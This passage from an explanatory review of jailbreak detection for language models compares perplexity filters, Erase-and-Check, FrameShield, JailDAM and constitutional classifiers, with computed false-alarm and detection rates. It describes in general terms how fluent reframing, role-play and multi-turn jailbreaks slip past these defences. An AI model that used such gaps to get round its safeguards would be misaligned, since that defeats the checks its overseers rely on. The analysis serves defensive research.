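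An automatic fallback avoids the backlog but may give worse answers. If the main model is right 98% of the time and a simpler one 80%, sending 2.8% of inputs to the simpler model gives an overall accuracy of 97.5%. Sending 66.2% lowers it to 86%. This calculation generously assumes that the main model is still 98% accurate on the inputs it accepts.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the system's full load, not just the few rejections seen in tests on ordinary data. But if reviewers can check all 10,000 inputs, there may be little reason to use the model. A proven limit on how often an attacker can force a rejection would allow a smaller fallback, but the certificates in these tests do not provide one. Without a full-capacity fallback or a proven limit, an overloaded operator may be tempted to accept uncertified answers, which would let through the attacks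 that the certificates were meant to stop.

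## Treating unusual prompts to language models as anomalies

Language models face a different kind of attack from image classifiers. Developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with making weapons, and a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get an answer anyway. An operator can put a detector in front of the model to reject jailbreaks. Since nobody knows what the next jailbreak will look like, several researchers have built detectors that learn what harmless prompts look like and reject prompts that differ from them.

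### No ordinary prompt to stay close to

Most of the guarantees in earlier sections assume that the attacker starts from an ordinary input and changes it only a little. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that this assumption makes little sense for prompts. People don't check a prompt before the model reads it, so the attacker gains little by making the attack inconspicuous. The attacker can write any text that fits into the model's input, which usually has room for far more than a jailbreak needs, so Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply either.

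Certificates for text exist, but they cover only particular edits. Erase-and-Check, for example, protects against attackers who add up to d tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a harmful request. It deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to d, and runs a filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. One of these versions is the bare request, so the system catches the attack whenever the filter catches that request. With d = 20, this takes 21 checks, and each adds a chance of a false alarm.

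If the attacker writes the whole prompt as one fluent piece, no deletion leaves a bare request, and the guarantee does not apply. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested 100 fluent jailbreaks from public sources on six models that anyone can download. On average, 13.3% succeeded without a defence and 13.2% with Erase-and-Check, whether it could delete up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. The models' own training mattered far more, since four of the six refused all 100 prompts without any defence.

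### Perplexity filters

In 2023, the best-known automated jailbreaks added a string of gibberish to a harmful request. Perplexity filters reject such text because a language model finds it improbable. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the perplexity of n tokens is

exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)), summed over the n tokens.

If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. If every token has a probability of 1/1,000, it is 1,000.

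A long prompt can hide a short string of gibberish. If 180 tokens each have a probability of 1/10 and the last 20 each have a probability of 1/1,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 16. A windowed filter avoids this problem by scoring short runs of tokens separately. With runs of ten, the last two runs would each have a perplexity of 1,000.

Jain and colleagues tested both filters on jailbreaks containing a 20-token string found by automated search. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filters let those requests through for the model to refuse. On each of five models, both filters caught at least 99% of the jailbreaks.

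This threshold doesn't control the rate of false alarms, as one set at a percentile of harmless prompts' scores would. The plain filter rejected 6.3% of ordinary instructions on average and the windowed one 8.9%, reaching 16% on one model. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high for outright rejection and suggested sending suspicious prompts to other defences instead. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) adds that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so one threshold may not suit every topic.

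Perplexity filters look for improbable strings, which fluent jailbreaks don't contain. In tests by Pratap and colleagues, such a filter flagged no jailbreaks in 3,000 records, though these came from only 100 prompts, each counted for six models and five thresholds. A stricter threshold would hardly have helped, because it would have rejected harmless prompts first. Pratap and colleagues describe the boundary as fully inverted, meaning that the jailbreaks had lower perplexity than harmless text.

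The same test shows how noisy such comparisons are. Jailbreaks against one model, Phi-4, succeeded 24% of the time without the filter and 11% with it, but the filter flagged nothing, so it cannot have caused the drop. Pratap and colleagues blame a different defence, which alters random characters, for a 14-point rise on the same model, but that may also be noise.

### FrameShield

Newer detectors examine the language model's internal activity instead of the prompt's wording. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a prompt's goal, what it asks for, from its framing, how it presents the request. A user who wants advice on protecting a film from piracy can ask for it directly or ask for a scene in which a character explains it. Many fluent jailbreaks keep a harmful goal and change only the framing, so the paper's detector, FrameShield, looks for unusual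 framings.

Farzam and colleagues first train a small network on pairs of prompts that share either a goal or a framing. It turns the language model's activity into two lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. FrameShield uses only the framing list, v. It collects these lists for about 1,200 harmless prompts, computes their mean μ, and finds the directions in which they vary, ordered from most to least. For a new prompt, it computes

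z_i = (distance of v from μ along direction i) / (standard deviation of the harmless prompts along direction i).

It then drops the first r directions, which together account for 80% of the variance, and adds up the squares of the rest:

score = z²_(r+1) + z²_(r+2) + … + z²_d.

Summing over all d directions would give the squared Mahalanobis distance. FrameShield keeps only the directions in which harmless prompts vary least, which makes it similar to Hendrycks and Gimpel's image detector, which succeeded on handwritten digits because of the images' black border.

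The threshold is the 95th percentile of harmless scores. If the harmless framings follow a Gaussian distribution, the score follows a chi-squared distribution with d − r degrees of freedom. With 100 remaining directions, the 95th percentile is about 124. FrameShield therefore accepts a prompt that is one standard deviation from the mean in every direction, which scores 100, and rejects one that is 1.2 standard deviations away in every direction, which scores 144.

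### What the 5% threshold delivers

The nominal false alarm rate is 5%, but the actual rate is probably higher. With only 1,200 prompts, the smallest measured variances tend to be too small, and dividing by them inflates the scores of new prompts. Conformal methods avoid this problem by setting the threshold on separate prompts.

Farzam and colleagues report accuracy and F1 rather than false alarm rates, but if half the test prompts are harmful, these two scores determine both the miss rate and the false alarm rate. F1 is 2T / (2T + E), where T is the share of all test prompts that are correctly detected jailbreaks and E is the share of wrong decisions. For Llama2-7B, accuracy was 0.58 and F1 was 0.70, so E is 0.42 and T is about 0.49. On the assumption of an even split, the detector caught about 98% of the harmful prompts. The harmless prompts it accepted were 0.58 − 0.49 = 0.09 of all prompts,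 or 18% of the harmless half, so the false alarm rate was about 82%.

The table applies this calculation to four of the eight models tested. One version of FrameShield uses the model's final layer. The other uses the layer that best separates 125 harmless prompts from 125 harmful ones, so it needs some known jailbreaks. The estimated rates could be off by about five points because the published scores are rounded.

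| Model and layer | Accuracy | F1 | Estimated detection rate | Estimated false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, final | 0.58 | 0.70 | 98% | 82% |
| Llama2-7B, selected | 0.80 | 0.79 | 75% | 15% |
| Vicuna-7B, final | 0.67 | 0.75 | 99% | 65% |
| Vicuna-7B, selected | 0.81 | 0.79 | 71% | 9% |
| Llama3-8B, final | 0.82 | 0.79 | 68% | 4% |
| Llama3-8B, selected | 0.76 | 0.69 | 53% | 1% |
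| Qwen2.5-7B, final | 0.79 | 0.76 | 67% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, selected | 0.94 | 0.93 | about 90% | a few percent |

The even split is an assumption, but for the false alarm rate on Llama2-7B to be 5%, about nine in ten test prompts would have to be harmful, which is unlikely. The same nominal threshold therefore seems to give very different false alarm rates on different models, so an operator would have to measure the rate on each one.

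FrameShield still improves on JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses internal activity. On the eight models, JBShield's accuracy ranged from 0.59 to 0.75, and FrameShield's ranged from 0.74 to 0.94 when it used a selected layer.

It is less clear that FrameShield works by recognising unusual framings. Farzam and colleagues made many of the harmless prompts by putting a harmless goal into the framing of a jailbreak, so harmful and harmless prompts often have similar framings. The separation of goal and framing is also incomplete. For Llama3-8B, the framing explains 22% of the variation in the framing list and the goal explains 18%. Some of the detector's success may therefore come from information about the goal.

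That would matter when users ask about new subjects. Farzam and colleagues also built the reference set from some categories of goal and tested the detector on others. Accuracy changed little on some models, but the best result in the table, for Qwen2.5-7B with a selected layer, fell from 0.94 to 0.65.

### Unfamiliar prompts and malicious prompts

A detector built only from harmless prompts measures how unfamiliar a new prompt is. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025), which studies models that take pictures as well as text, shows that this approach can appear to work well in an easy test but quickly fails in a harder one.

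The easy test used 414 harmless inputs from one collection as the reference set. The test inputs were the roughly 100 remaining inputs from that collection and jailbreaks from three other collections. Two simple detectors compared each input with the reference set using the activity of a middle layer of LLaVA, the protected model. One measured the distance to the input's three nearest neighbours, and the other measured the Mahalanobis distance. The nearest-neighbour detector had a ranking score of 96.4% and the Mahalanobis detector 99.4%, compared with 95.5% for JailDAM, a more elaborate detector that also learns only from harmless inputs.

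All the harmless test inputs came from the same collection as the reference set, and all the jailbreaks came from elsewhere. A detector could therefore do well by recognising the collection, whether or not it could recognise malice. The harder test added harmless inputs of unfamiliar kinds, such as questions about medical images, and applied JailDAM to them:

| Test of JailDAM | Ranking score | Share of jailbreaks detected | Share of alarms that were true |
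|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmless inputs | 91.3% | 97.6% | 94.9% |
| Unfamiliar harmless inputs added | 70.6% | 94.5% | 56.9% |

JailDAM still caught almost all the jailbreaks, but its false alarms rose from about 5 to about 76 for every 100 jailbreaks caught. In real use, where jailbreaks are much rarer than in this test, nearly all its alarms would be false. The study doesn't report results on the harder test for the two simple detectors, but they would probably have the same problem because they also measure unfamiliarity.

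The study's remedy is to use known malicious inputs as well, and to score each new input by

distance from harmless examples − distance from malicious examples.

Suppose a question about an X-ray is 10 units from the nearest harmless examples and 12 from the nearest malicious ones, while a jailbreak is 6 from the nearest harmless examples and 2 from the nearest malicious ones. A detector that uses only the distance to harmless examples cannot catch the jailbreak without also rejecting the X-ray question, which is further from them. Subtracting the distance to malicious examples from the distance to harmless ones gives the X-ray question a score of −2 and the jailbreak a score of 4, so a threshold of 0 separates them.

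On a mixed test with a type of attack left out of training, JailDAM detected 70.6% of malicious inputs with a false alarm rate of 27.1%. Using the difference raised its detection rate to 93.4% but lowered the false alarm rate only to 24.4%. The best nearest-neighbour version on LLaVA's own activity detected 94.1% with a false alarm rate of 10.1%, which is much lower but still too high for most uses.

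Detectors that use examples of known attacks can also miss new kinds of attack. Neither the nearest-neighbour nor the Mahalanobis version could detect jailbreaks spread over several messages until it was given examples of them, but five to ten examples were enough to improve detection greatly.

### Leaving out one type of jailbreak

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, tested more directly whether a detector can recognise a new kind of jailbreak. They trained BERT, a small language model, to tell jailbreaks from other prompts, which makes it an ordinary classifier rather than an anomaly detector. They sorted the jailbreaks by strategy. For each of five types, they removed all examples of that type from the training data and then tested the classifier on it.

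The classifier detected between 92% and 100% of the unseen type. It did best on two types in which the user asks the model to act as though it had special permissions, probably because similar types remained in the training data. It did worst on appeals to ethics, the most distinctive type. A classifier trained on randomly chosen examples of every type detected 98.3%.

The classifier may have seen examples of the held-out types during training. Other classifiers had labelled most of the jailbreaks by type, with an accuracy reported only as above 80%, so some examples of a held-out type may have stayed in the training data under the wrong label. A prompt can also use several strategies at once, so prompts labelled as one type may have included a held-out strategy too.

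*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) reports less success with a classifier trained on a model's internal activity. The system skips the model's layers where the classifier finds signs of a jailbreak. It stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted the answers to 6 of 100 harmless prompts. Most of the jailbreaks that got through used role-play. All these detection rates come from fixed collections of prompts, and adaptive attacks generally lower them.

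### Classifiers trained on defined harmful content

Another approach is to define what the model must not help with and train a classifier to recognise it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does this with constitutional classifiers. Its staff write rules about what is allowed, and language models generate training examples from those rules. In an example from *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making certain controlled chemicals. The classifier should therefore flag a fluently worded request for a recipe for one of those chemicals, but not an unusual homework question.

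According to Anthropic, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that uses less compute and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear classifier, called a probe, monitors the protected model's internal activity throughout each conversation. When the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model also scores the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. Both score the protected model's answer together with the prompt, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

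The probe uses the same kind of information as FrameShield, and Cunningham and colleagues also set its threshold on ordinary inputs. In one test, their threshold flagged 0.1% of a public collection of real conversations. Even at this high threshold, only about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts produced a harmful answer that the probe missed. The probe can use such a high threshold because it was trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless conversations, while FrameShield's reference set contains only harmless prompts.

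For a month from December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the full system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all conversations. Some of the flagged conversations may have been real attacks, so at most 500 in every million were false alarms. At its nominal rate, FrameShield would raise about 50,000 false alarms per million. The comparison somewhat favors the constitutional classifier, because it covers only a few subjects, while FrameShield is meant to catch jailbreaks on any subject.

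People hired to break the system made about 198,000 attempts over roughly 1,700 hours. They found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Attackers found 13 in the original design in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, one would expect 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The new system is probably harder to break, but one successful attack is too few to be sure. These figures are still more informative than a detection rate on old jailbreaks, because the attackers could change their approach when it failed.

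Content filters raise few false alarms only when their rules forbid a narrow range of content. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that at first even "What is protein?" set off the filter. An anomaly detector would probably have accepted such a common question. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 93.2% to 55.6% when the safeguards intervened.
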